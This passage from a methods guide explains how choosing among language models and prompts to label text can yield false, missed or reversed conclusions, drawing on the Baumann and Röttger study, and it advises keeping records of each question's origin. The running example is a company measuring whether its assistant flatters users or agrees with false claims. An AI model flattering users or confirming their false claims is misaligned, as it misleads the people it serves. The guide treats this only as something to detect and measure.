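The company may want to know whether its new assistant flatters users more than the old one did. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how often such comparisons go wrong when a language model supplies the labels. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

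They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Each hypothesis compared how common a label was in two groups of texts. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference and the human labels didn't, if they missed a difference that the human labels showed, or if they reversed its direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

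risk = ½ × (rate of false differences + rate of missed differences + rate of reversed differences)

For GPT-4o, the three rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, so the risk was about 31%. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% from labels chosen at random. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as political ideology.

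Accurate labels reduced the risk without removing it. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. (The score was a weighted F1, in which common categories count for more.)

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed false differences for 69.7% of hypotheses.

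Part of this comes from the number of attempts. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, and 90 independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one false difference 99% of the time. The actual tests weren't independent, because they used the same texts. Even so, the figures for deliberate searching are a poor measure of how reliable any one combination is. The 31% is more relevant to a company that makes one reasonable choice and sticks to it.

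That figure isn't a reliable guide to current models either. All 18 models are old, and the researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens (short pieces of text), which left almost no room for reasoning. Some of the "wrong" conclusions also came from results near the threshold for significance, where changing a few labels can change the conclusion and the result from human labels is also uncertain. But the researchers removed texts on which the human labelers disagreed, so ordinary data may be harder to label.

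Before looking at the results, the company should write down which comparison it cares about and which models and prompts it will try. It should then report the result for every combination of model and prompt. If the answer depends on the combination, the human-labeled sample is the better guide. Baumann and colleagues found false differences in about 10% of cases when they used 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels. But such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections had a similar drawback, and they can't fix a gap in the definition.

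This check catches conclusions that depend on an arbitrary choice of model or prompt, but not an omission that every combination shares.

### Record where each question came from

Throughout these steps, the company should keep a record of which model and version wrote each question, the full prompt, the date, and any changes people made afterward. It should do the same for the answering model and its settings. Baumann and colleagues recommend documenting every combination of model and prompt a project tried, including those it rejected. For revisions, Tai and Li log the old and new wording, the reason, the error they were trying to fix, and the effect they expected.

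A record makes errors easier to trace, though it doesn't catch them by itself. If the classifier misses false agreement, the company can see whether the draft never covered it or an editor removed it, and which other classifiers used questions from the same draft. The record also helps the company avoid choosing a reviewer model closely related to the one that wrote the draft. The company should save the drafts and answers as well, because it may be unable to produce them again after the provider retires the model.

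The record should include any labeled examples in the prompt, because they can override a new definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tested this by swapping the definitions of pairs of categories, including assassination and terrorism in the data from Pakistan. When the examples kept their old labels, Llama 3.3 70B scored an F1 of 0.392 on the Pakistani reports, measured against the new definitions. It scored 0.793 when the researchers relabeled the same examples to match. If the company adds false agreement to its definition, it must also relabel any example reply that confirms a false claim but is labeled "not flattering".
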